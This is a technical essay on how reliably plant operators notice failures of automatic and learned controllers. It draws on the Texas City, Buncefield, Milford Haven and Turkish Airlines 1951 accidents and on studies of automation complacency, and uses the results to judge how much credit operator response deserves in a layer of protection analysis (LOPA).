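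The operator had good reasons to believe the reading. He expected the level to decline as the tower heated up, and the reading fell from 97% to 79% between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. The night shift's logbook entry was so brief that he thought only the tower had been filled, so he supposed that liquid was leaving it to fill the other equipment, which was in fact already full.

The alarms supported this view. The transmitter's own high-level alarm, set at 72%, had sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed active all day, so it gave no new warning. A separate high-level switch should have triggered a second alarm at about 78%, but it had failed. Nobody in the control room knew the switch's setting, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

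Two other readings contradicted the level reading. At 10:10 a.m. the display showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving through the bottom valve, which the operator knew was shut. The valve equation gives zero flow through a shut valve. Shortly before the restart, he had opened the same valve to 70% for three minutes and seen a flow of 12,000 barrels a day. If the valve was roughly linear, a flow of 4,100 would need an opening of about 24%. A program like Bellingham's would easily have detected a mismatch that large.

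That check would have pointed to a faulty flowmeter, but the tower would still have been filling. Comparing the flows in and out was more important. Even with the false reading of 4,100 barrels a day, almost 16,000 barrels a day more were entering than leaving, or about 660 an hour. Over three hours this comes to some 2,000 barrels, while the level reading fell.

The control system showed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate the difference. The startup procedure did not tell operators to calculate it or show them how. The same operator was running two other process units. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the separate screens made the imbalance less obvious.

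At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose sharply because the liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom, which was not unusual, as the pressure had passed its alarm point in 14 of the previous 19 startups. At about the same time, nearly three hours after the feed had resumed, the operator became concerned that nothing was leaving the tower. He began to open the bottom valve at 12:42, and liquid started to flow out at 12:59.

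By 1:02 p.m. the outflow matched the inflow at 20,500 barrels a day, but the tower was more than 90% full. Comparing the two readings would not have revealed this, because equal flows mean that the amount of liquid has stopped changing but don't show how much there is. The hot liquid leaving the tower also warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, and the contents expanded further. The tower overflowed at 1:14, and the vapour exploded six minutes later.

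### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

A false trend at Texas City moved in the expected direction. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, the trend stopped moving altogether.

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* is the official account of the explosion. HSE and the Environment Agency make up the authority, which regulates major accident hazards in England and Wales. Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, began receiving petrol from a pipeline at 6:50 p.m. Its level gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning, but the tank kept filling, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in its roof. A separate high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline's valves was inoperable. The vapour exploded just after 6:01 and injured more than 40 people.

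The gauge's three high-level alarms all used the stuck reading, so none could sound. The supervisors in the control room relied on those alarms and did not follow the level continuously. Their single screen for the gauges could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

A flat line is strong evidence of a fault if the viewer knows that the tank is filling. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports that petrol was entering the tank at 550 m³/h. At that rate, the level should have risen by about 9% of the tank's capacity every hour. By 5:37 a.m. about 1,400 m³ had gone in, nearly a quarter of the tank, but the reading had not changed. A program that compared the level with the flow and tolerated a difference of 1% of capacity would have raised an alarm within about seven minutes,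 with almost two and a half hours to spare.

The supervisors could not make this comparison because they had no separate flow reading for this pipeline and could not see whether it was running. In theory they could calculate the flow from how fast the tank filled, but that rate came from the same gauge. If the gauge stuck, the calculated flow would be zero, which would match the unchanging level. Shortly before the explosion the flow increased from 550 to 900 m³/h, and nobody told them.

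The level could also stay constant for a harmless reason, if a tank was filling from the pipeline and supplying road tankers at the same rate. There is also evidence that the supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. Later versions of the gauging software, which the depot did not have, could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data did not match.

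People at Buncefield had noticed this fault before. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, roughly once a week. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes the maintenance contractor came. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, points out that the gauge was working whenever the engineer left, so the problem appeared to be solved. Not every episode went into the fault log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

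This record is weak evidence for the detection credit, even though one disaster in about 14 episodes is close to a PFD of 0.1. A stuck gauge does no harm until the tank is nearly full, so in the earlier episodes someone may have noticed after many hours and still been in time. The count also can't include any episode that cleared itself before anyone looked.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a control valve was shut when the control system indicated that it was open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists this among the causes of the accident. Pumps kept feeding flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet was closed.

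This is the second or third row of the valve table, depending on where the indication came from. On some displays, "open" means only that the controller has commanded the valve to open, and on others the indication comes from a sensor on the stem. Either way, the valve equation would reveal the contradiction between an "open" indication and no flow. The operators at Milford Haven would have had to notice it during a plant upset. HSE also found that too many alarms had made their response less effective, and that they had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

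As at Texas City, the display made matters worse by dividing the unit into small sections with no overview. The control system did not calculate how much material was building up, and the operators did not know how to calculate it. HSE recommended overview screens and, where appropriate, summaries of the flows in and out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cited that recommendation in its report ten years later because the Texas City control system had neither.

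### What the operator of the example reactor would see

In all three accidents, instruments or valves had failed, and other information about the plant contradicted the false reading, though at Buncefield that information was not in the control room. By contrast, every instrument and valve works correctly when the learned controller moves the example reactor from 80 °C and 100 kg/h to 72 °C and 115 kg/h.

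The valve check finds no fault on the feed line or the cooling line. If the feed valve is linear and delivers 100 kg/h at 50% open, it moves to 57.5% and delivers 115 kg/h. The cooling valve opens exactly as far as the temperature controller signals it to. The temperature and feed trends each show a step and then a flat line, as they would in any loop that is working correctly.

Only the cooling shows anything unusual. The table below assumes a sudden change and cooling proportional to the cooling valve's opening, with 200 MJ/h at fully open. The last column gives the heat that the incoming feed could release minus the heat that the reaction is releasing.

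| Time | Feed | Cooling load | Cooling valve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 kg/h | 100 MJ/h | 50% | 0 |
| Once the vessel has cooled | 115 kg/h | 45 MJ/h | 23% | 70 MJ/h |
| 30 minutes later | 115 kg/h | 71 MJ/h | 35% | 44 MJ/h |
| 1 hour later | 115 kg/h | 87 MJ/h | 43% | 28 MJ/h |
| 2 hours later | 115 kg/h | 104 MJ/h | 52% | 11 MJ/h |
| Eventually | 115 kg/h | 115 MJ/h | 58% | 0 |

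The cooling valve opens wide for a few minutes to bring the temperature down, then drops to 23% and climbs for several hours. To an operator, the plant appears to be running well, since the temperature is steady, the plant is processing more reagent than usual, and there is plenty of spare cooling. The valve's slow climb looks like a return to normal. After about an hour and 40 minutes, the valve passes 50%, its usual position. By then the vessel holds about 110 kg of unreacted reagent, more than twice the normal amount.

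An operator could still find the fault by comparing the feed trend with the cooling load trend. The feed has risen by 15% while the cooling load has fallen by 55%, and a reaction that gives off heat should not behave like that for long. If the reaction releases 1 MJ per kilogram of reagent, a difference of 70 MJ/h in the heat balance means that 70 kg of unreacted reagent is building up in the vessel every hour.

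The difference shrinks as the reagent builds up. After t hours it is

difference = 70 × exp(−0.91t) MJ/h

Over all time, the difference adds up to 70 ÷ 0.91, or about 77 MJ, which matches the 77 kg rise in unreacted reagent from 50 to 127 kg. The evidence is clearest at the start, when the vessel holds only 50 kg, and has disappeared by the time the vessel is most dangerous. An operator who comes on shift four hours after the change sees 115 kg/h of feed and almost 115 MJ/h of cooling, which agree. Texas City was in much the same position at 1:02 p.m., when the flows balanced and the tower was nearly full. To find the 127 kg, the operator would have to go back through the trends and add up the differences since the change.

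A rate limit weakens the early evidence. If the controller spreads the change over an hour, cooling the contents by 8 °C adds 16 MJ/h to the cooling load during that hour and partly hides the drop in heat release. The cooling load starts at about 116 MJ/h, falls to 86 by the end of the hour, drops to 70 when the temperature stops falling, and then rises towards 115. The cooling valve never goes below 35%. The largest difference is 45 MJ/h, compared with 70 without the limit, and it comes an hour later.

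The operator might also recognise that 72 °C is an odd temperature for this reactor. The operating procedures that Downes and Goteti describe record such knowledge in a table for each important quantity, which gives a typical value, a target range, and the alarm and shutdown limits. In their example, a column has a typical pressure of 230, a target range of 215 to 240, and a high alarm at 240. A similar table for the reactor would give 80 °C and 100 kg/h as typical, and the controller could not overwrite it. But if the controller departs from the typical values every day and the plant runs well, an operator has little reason to call anyone when it settles at 72 °C.

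## How often people notice that automation has failed

In the example reactor, the operator has about an hour to notice that the learned controller is malfunctioning, while the cooling valve climbs from 23% open back towards its usual 50%. Valve positions also vary during normal operation, so the operator has to judge how unusual a position must be to be worth checking.

### Signals, noise and needless checks

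Signal detection theory describes how operators judge whether a controller has failed. If the operator reacts, the result is a hit when there is a fault and a false alarm when there isn't. If the operator doesn't react to a fault, the result is a miss. The balance between these outcomes depends on sensitivity, which is how far a fault moves the reading compared with its ordinary scatter, and on the cut-off, which is how far the reading must move before the operator reacts.

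Suppose the valve's ordinary positions are normally distributed around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The operator looks at the valve once an hour and calculates a heat balance whenever its position is below the cut-off. The table shows how many needless heat balances this would cause in a year of normal running, and the chance of noticing the fault if the operator looks at a random moment in the first hour after the vessel has cooled.

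| Cut-off | Needless checks per year | Chance of noticing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 45% open | 1,390 | 91% |
| 40% open | 199 | 74% |
| 35% open | 12 | 51% |
| 30% open | 0.3 | 29% |

To achieve a PFD of 0.1, the operator would have to use the 45% cut-off, which would mean doing a needless heat balance nearly four times a day. If the controller fails once in ten years, the operator would do about 15,000 needless heat balances for every fault found. Most people would lower their cut-off within weeks.

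According to the theory, they would be partly right to do so. Sensitivity, written d′, is the shift in the reading divided by its standard deviation. Half an hour after the vessel has cooled, the valve is at 35%, so d′ = 15 ÷ 5 = 3. The cut-off with the lowest average cost then lies this many standard deviations below 50%:

d′/2 + ln(odds against a fault × cost of a needless check ÷ cost of a miss) / d′

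If the fault is visible for one hour in ten years, the odds against it being visible at any one look are about 87,600 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless check, the formula gives 1.5 + ln(87.6)/3, or about 3. The best cut-off is therefore 35%, and an operator who uses it misses the fault about half the time. If one look in ten showed a fault, the best cut-off would be about 50%, and the operator would almost never miss a fault.

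An explosion might cost a million times as much as a heat balance, in which case the cut-off should be about 47%. But operators learn their cut-offs mainly from experience, and with a reliable controller nearly all of that experience is of checks that found nothing.

Greater sensitivity works better than a stricter cut-off. If a display removed half of the valve's ordinary scatter, the chance of noticing the fault would rise from 51% to 89% for an operator making 12 needless checks a year.

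### Gauges that a computer also watches

People who control a system by hand tend to notice a change in it sooner than people who watch an automatic controller do the work. Wickens and Kessel found this in the late 1970s with a tracking task in which the controlled system suddenly began to respond differently. A person steering sees the wrong response to each movement, which a person watching has to infer from the autopilot's behaviour. Tracking happens over seconds and a reactor changes over hours, so the size of the advantage may not carry over. Even so, operators will probably be slower to notice a change in any plant where a learned controller takes over adjustments they used to make.

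In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested what people notice once software has taken over a task. In their first experiment, 24 young adults used a simple flight simulator, where they kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges for abnormal readings, and kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps. In some ten-minute periods, software took over one of these tasks and occasionally did it badly, letting the target drift slowly, reacting late to a gauge or switching off a pump too late.

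These lapses resemble in-range failures, since the software kept working and no warning appeared. The researchers had asked participants to note any lapses and report them afterwards. Participants reported 50% of the drifts, 40% of the late reactions to gauges and 25% of the late pump switches. Each figure comes from only six people, and participants may have noticed some lapses but forgotten them, because the researchers did not ask for a report after every period. Even the highest of these rates would give a PFD of 0.5 in a LOPA.

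The second experiment, also with 24 adults, concerned outright failures. For twelve ten-minute blocks, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program watched the gauges. The program corrected most of the 16 malfunctions in each block. Participants had ten seconds to spot each of the others from a shift in the gauge's pointer, while a green "OK" light stayed on. For some participants, the program corrected the same number in every block, either 14 or 9, and for others it alternated between the two.

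The participants whose program alternated were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those with a constant program. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-program group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

Detection did not differ significantly between people whose constant program corrected 14 malfunctions and those whose program corrected 9. This surprised the researchers, because signal detection theory predicts more misses when failures are rarer. The groups were small, however, and failures were common in both. The researchers had expected constancy to matter because people may form a fixed opinion early on of a device that always behaves the same way. A learned controller that has run for four years without trouble is about as constant as automation can be.

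Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) also found that the disadvantage of constant reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the program was. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because other tasks took their attention. This matters for control rooms where one person watches several process units.

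Two features of the experiment probably made detection easier than it would be in a plant. Even the better program missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or about 105,000 a year, which is a million times the customary rate for a control loop. The researchers had also told participants that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed. But participants had only ten seconds to catch each malfunction, and a plant operator usually has much longer.

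### A missed fault after nine correct alerts

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a later experiment that is closer to control-room work. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controls kept the oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within their target ranges, but occasionally a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor failed. A computer aid raised an alert, named the fault and suggested a repair.

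The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

In the test, 14 faults occurred in 100 minutes. The aid correctly announced the first nine but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to respond before a reading crossed the outer boundary of its target range, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses during practice. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the other group failed to respond in time.

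A general warning was evidently a poor substitute for seeing the aid fail. After one unannounced miss, the warned students did almost as well as the others, but in a plant the first miss may destroy the site. The practice misses also came earlier in the same session as the test, so the results don't show whether the benefit would last the year between drills at a typical site.

The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, so the true rates could be anywhere from 44% to 97% in the first and from 2% to 52% in the second. The evidence that the groups differ is stronger, since a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

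The students had to click on a reading to see it for ten seconds, so the researchers could count how often they looked. Between alerts, students who had experienced misses requested about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. But someone can look at a reading without noticing that it is wrong, and the students who caught the first miss had not looked significantly more often than those who overlooked it.

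Bahner and colleagues used a normative model, an idea from Moray and Inagaki, to judge how thoroughly students checked each diagnosis. The model lists the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. Without such a standard, a researcher can't tell a careless operator from one who sensibly spends little time on a reliable system. On average, the students looked at about 60% of the listed readings. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, whether or not they had experienced misses in practice.

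That result fits an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the plant more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. However, Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust can spread from one function of a system to another. If the narrower effect applies to learned controllers, an operator who has seen one control a level badly may watch the level more closely but still trust the controller with temperature.

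### Alarmed faults, with and without AI advice

People have much less trouble detecting a fault when an alarm signals it. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 volunteers on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and some were staff who knew the process.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a temperature control in the heat recovery section failed, a flood of alarms followed, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the 18-minute test.

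The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23 and gave each group more help than the one before. The second group had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen instead of on paper, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover. From the data of 87 participants, the researchers fitted a statistical model, a Bayesian network, which gave the following probabilities of success:

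| Fault | No added support | Prioritised alarms | On-screen procedures added | AI advice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nitrogen supply | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Temperature control, with alarm flood | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

All the groups would comfortably meet a PFD of 0.1 in the easy case, but even the best group would fail about half the time in the hard case. Anyone who applies a single number to "operator responds to alarm" has to explain which row it comes from.

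The AI advice helped with the two easier faults. Participants who had it reacted and recovered faster, and fewer alarms sounded because they dealt with the faults earlier. It is unclear whether the advice helped with the hardest fault. The Bayesian network ranks the AI group below the group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures (0.31 against 0.52), but a logistic regression on the same data ranks the AI group highest (0.45 against 0.38). Amazu and colleagues also compared error rates directly and found that adding the AI made no significant difference for this fault.

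The study's main aim was to predict failures from records that a control system already keeps, such as the number of alarms and the displays that an operator opens. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of the outcomes correctly, compared with about 72% for a model that always predicted success. On average, the network identified about 18 of every 23 failures.

The most informative variable was the number of alarms over the whole session. Participants who are losing control of the plant set off more alarms, so this number is partly a result of the failure the model is meant to predict. To give a warning in time to help, the model would have to predict well from the first few minutes alone, which is harder.

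In this experiment, how quickly participants switched the failed control to manual had no measurable connection with their success. Their own ratings of how well they understood the situation strongly predicted success, although these ratings may partly reflect how well the session had gone. Every fault in the experiment had an alarm, so the results cannot be used to estimate a detection rate for in-range failures.

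### Licensed nuclear operators

The experiments so far mostly tested students or other novices with a few hours of practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied automation in nuclear control rooms for two decades, doubt that their results apply to working plants.

Much of the argument concerns a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation does more of a task, people perform better and have less work while it functions properly, but perform worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 studies had participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

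One paper examined these four studies separately and added an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room. The pattern largely disappeared. Across the five studies, more automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another, and had no effect on it in the other three. In the simulator experiment, the operators' awareness of the situation improved as the procedures became more automated, and the effect was large.

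This is good evidence against the assumption that automation always causes experts to lose track of the plant. But the comparison gives no figure for the nuclear operators' performance after the automation failed. In the same comparison, air traffic controllers' performance after a failure did not depend on the amount of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, set out to test the lumberjack effect directly, with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator. They did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The objection has some force, because the effect is that people gain something while the automation works and lose something when it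 fails, and if an experiment produces no gain, it is hard to say what the loss would have been.

For a hazard review, a LOPA team needs to know the share of failures that operators catch, and neither side has quite that number. Jamieson and Skraaning's results compare more automation with less. That comparison would show no effect if operators missed half of the failures at both levels of automation, or if they caught every failure at both.

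In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers are also unclear about what an automation failure is. Definitions can be too narrow or too broad, they say, which limits what models of human performance can explain. They describe three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow view. Learned controllers raise the same problem. In the example reactor, every component works and the controller does what it learned in training, so an experimenter who counts only broken components as failures would never measure whether people notice this case.

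Experiments with working operators are expensive and need access to a suitable simulator. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists such experiments from 1997 onward, most of them run in the simulator at Halden in Norway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also used published laboratory work with novices and a database of operators' training scenarios, and it considers that each of these sources has strengths and weaknesses.

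Licensed operators know the plant, work in crews and take the task seriously, so they should be better than students at noticing faults. But anyone tested in a simulator expects something to go wrong within an hour or two. In signal detection terms, operators in these tests use a cut-off suited to frequent faults. On a quiet night in the plant, years after the last failure, the same operators would probably use a higher one.

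### Catches that leave no record

Accident reports understate how often operators notice that automation has failed. If a control loop fails ten times and operators catch nine of the failures, investigators write about the one they missed, and the other nine may be recorded only in repair orders.

According to Lees, operators in the 1970s caught most instrument faults, and the signs were often fairly obvious. More recently, operators at Toledo in 2019 stopped the naphtha in time, and staff at Buncefield repeatedly freed a sticking gauge.

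Experience should help most by raising sensitivity. Someone who has run the example reactor for ten years knows that the cooling valve opens further on a hot afternoon, and allows for it. They can partly predict what looks like random scatter to a student, so the same small shift in the valve stands out more. If experience halved the apparent scatter, it would raise the chance of noticing the fault from 51% to 89%, the same benefit as the improved display. The experiments with students can't measure this advantage because a few hours of training aren't enough to acquire it.

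But familiarity can also lead operators to tolerate stranger behavior from a controller. In signal detection terms, the ENEOS operators' phone calls during the 2022 trial were false alarms. As the staff grew comfortable with the controller, its behavior probably had to be further from normal before they would call.

A second operator helps if the two look independently. With the cut-off at 35%, one operator has a 51% chance of noticing the reactor fault, and two who each look at a separate random moment have a 76% chance that at least one notices. The benefit shrinks if each assumes the other is watching, or if they discuss the valve and agree that it looks fine.

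Field rounds provide evidence that does not pass through the control system. An operator beside a pump can hear that it is running dry, and a gauge on the vessel may differ from the reading on the screen. But if rounds take place every four hours, the chance that one falls within the first 70 minutes after the reactor's setpoints change is 70/240, or 29%. Even then, the operator would find a local thermometer reading 72 °C, the same temperature shown in the control room.

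A sample of the vessel's contents would be more useful. Unreacted reagent normally makes up 5% of the contents, but with the wrong setpoints it rises to about 10% after 70 minutes and eventually to nearly 13%. Unlike the evidence from the cooling valve, this sign lasts as long as the setpoints are wrong and becomes clearer as the danger grows. A laboratory result might come too late to prevent the buildup, but it could still stop someone from warming the vessel back to 80 °C.

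At a shift change, the incoming operator has not watched the plant settle into an unusual state and may ask why the reactor is at 72 °C. The handover can reveal the malfunction only if the outgoing operator knows that the controller changed the setpoint and thinks the change is worth mentioning. At Texas City, the brief logbook entry instead contributed to the day shift's misunderstanding of where the liquid was.

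Lees proposed making the search for early signs of malfunction an explicit part of the operator's job. He argued that automation leaves operators with idle periods, which they could usefully spend on these checks because the exact timing is not critical. Timing is not critical for an instrument that wears slowly, but it is for the example reactor, where the discrepancy in the heat balance soon fades.

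To measure how often its operators notice faults, a plant has to count the faults they missed as well as those they caught. Suppose the operators log nine faults over a few years, and a search of the stored readings then finds eleven more that nobody reported at the time. The operators noticed 9 of the 20 faults, or 45%, but the logbook alone would have shown no misses.

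## From noticing a problem to taking the right action in time

Suppose that half an hour after the example reactor has cooled to 72 °C, the operator finds the cooling valve 35% open instead of the usual 50% and decides that something is odd. The operator has detected a problem but doesn't know what it is. In about 40 minutes, the reactor will hold 100 kg of unreacted reagent.

A low valve position can have several causes. The cooling water may be colder than usual, the pump may be delivering less reagent than the meter shows, the thermometer may be reading low, or the learned controller may have output a bad setpoint. Some of these are harmless, and the others require different responses.

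### Automation surprise

Most research on this stage comes from aviation. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, built on earlier work with Charles Billings on automation surprises, in which an automatic system does something its crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Pilots who described such events asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

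A pilot gives the system an instruction, the system later changes mode by its own rules, and the pilot still believes the old mode is active. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered this mistake not from the displays that report the automation's state but from the aircraft's strange behaviour, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there might be too little time to recover.

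In their account, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, when its users don't fully understand it, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A learned controller that writes setpoints meets the first condition by design. It probably meets the second too, since nobody wrote the function it follows. The feedback depends on how the screen is designed. The example reactor's operator sees 72 °C and 115 kg/h, but not why the controller chose those values or what it will do next.

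Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, measured surprise in two ways, one of which was a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. It asked for incidents in which the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed route, had surprised them, and 135 pilots replied. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In another incident, the aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The pilots eventually worked out that they had never corrected the cruising altitude in the computer after air traffic control stopped their climb 2,000 feet early.

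Pilots with a good story were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is weak evidence about frequency. The researchers also had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulator scenario. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with this type of cockpit, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks, such as changing the route. But when the researchers asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which sets the engine thrust and would have pushed the throttles forward again.

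Later in the scenario, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the indications had disappeared. Just over half could say what effect the loss would have at that height, and only 15% knew what effect it would have below 1,500 feet.

De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each experienced about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. This is weak evidence for a PFD of 0.1, because it counts only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, and most of those would have been harmless even if nobody had responded.

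Researchers disagree about what happens in the pilot's mind during an automation surprise. One model treats the surprise as an individual's failure to know or check what the automation was doing. Another treats it as part of sensemaking, in which people use their instruments and each other to build an explanation of events, and revise it when something no longer fits. *Models of Automation surprise* compared the two in a field study and found that the data fitted the sensemaking model well. If the sensemaking model is right, the operator who sees the valve at 35% will look for an explanation that fits the reading, and cold cooling water is one.

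### Bainbridge's argument

The simulator pilots did well at routine tasks and badly at unusual ones. Ten years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly with process plants in mind. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which includes most abnormal situations. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases without the practice that easier ones would have provided.

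Taking over a process requires manual skill. In studies Bainbridge cited, an experienced operator moved a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with few adjustments, while with an inexperienced operator the process oscillated around the target. She argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time becomes inexperienced, and then can't tell whether an oscillation comes from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

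Diagnosis also depends on knowledge that operators retain by using it, and on an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller starts without that picture. In the example reactor, 15 to 30 minutes is a large part of the 70 minutes available.

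Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A learned controller that holds the reactor steady at the wrong temperature falls far short of this.

She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown can work if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. To preserve skill, she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Unknown faults cannot be simulated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise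 switched the process to manual, though doing so would have kept the operators in practice.

Most of this was reasoning, supported by a few studies. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed case studies from three fields and found the same problems, despite faster and more reliable technology. Case studies can show that a problem persists, but they can't measure how much skill people lose. Casner and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2014, when they had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. For a hazard review, this is less reassuring than the opposite result would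 have been, because deciding which valve to open is harder than opening it.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The Board also commissioned *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a human factors researcher's study of the crew's actions.

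The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected signal. During the approach, the left-hand altimeter read −8 feet and transmitted that reading as valid. The autothrottle therefore kept using it and did not switch to the right-hand altimeter, whose reading was correct.

Just before a normal automatic landing, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare", which brings the engines to idle. Among other conditions, the radio height must be below 27 feet, the flaps must be extended past 12.5 degrees, and the aircraft must not be holding a selected altitude. The false reading already satisfied the height condition, and the flaps were far enough out. When the crew started down from 2,000 feet, the aircraft stopped holding its altitude, and the engines went to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter and kept raising the nose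 to stay on the descent path as the speed fell.

At first the crew wanted the engines at idle, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the descent path and it had to lose height and speed together. The display showed "RETARD", which it also shows for a mode pilots expect in an ordinary descent. Dekker counts 100 seconds of falling speed, of which the first 70 matched the crew's expectations. To detect the fault in the last 30 seconds, the crew would have had to notice that the speed did not stop falling at the selected 144 knots and that the mode did not change. People are much better at noticing an event than its absence, and the crew was busy with the landing checklist.

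The crew noticed the faulty altimeter early, but this didn't help because they had no way of knowing what the fault would do. About ten minutes before the crash, it set off false landing gear warnings, and the captain then said "radio altimeter". A third pilot, who was there to observe, mentioned the failure again about 70 seconds before the stall warning. But the pilots' manuals and training didn't explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. The crew probably thought that using the right autopilot protected them from the fault.

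The stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward almost at once, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning began, but no one applied full thrust for another six seconds. In simulator tests, the normal recovery technique worked until about five seconds after the warning. After that the aircraft stalled, and it needed at least 500 feet to recover but had no more than 450.

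The difference between the two pilots fits Bainbridge's argument. The first officer had recently practised stall recovery while qualifying for the aircraft type. The rules did not require experienced captains to repeat the exercise, and the captain had probably not done it for years. The Dutch Safety Board thought the recent training might explain the first officer's quick reaction.

Five years earlier, in 2004, Boeing's safety board had discussed two incidents in which a negative altimeter reading triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because the pilots received adequate warnings and could intervene in time. A LOPA team uses similar reasoning when it credits operator response as a safeguard.

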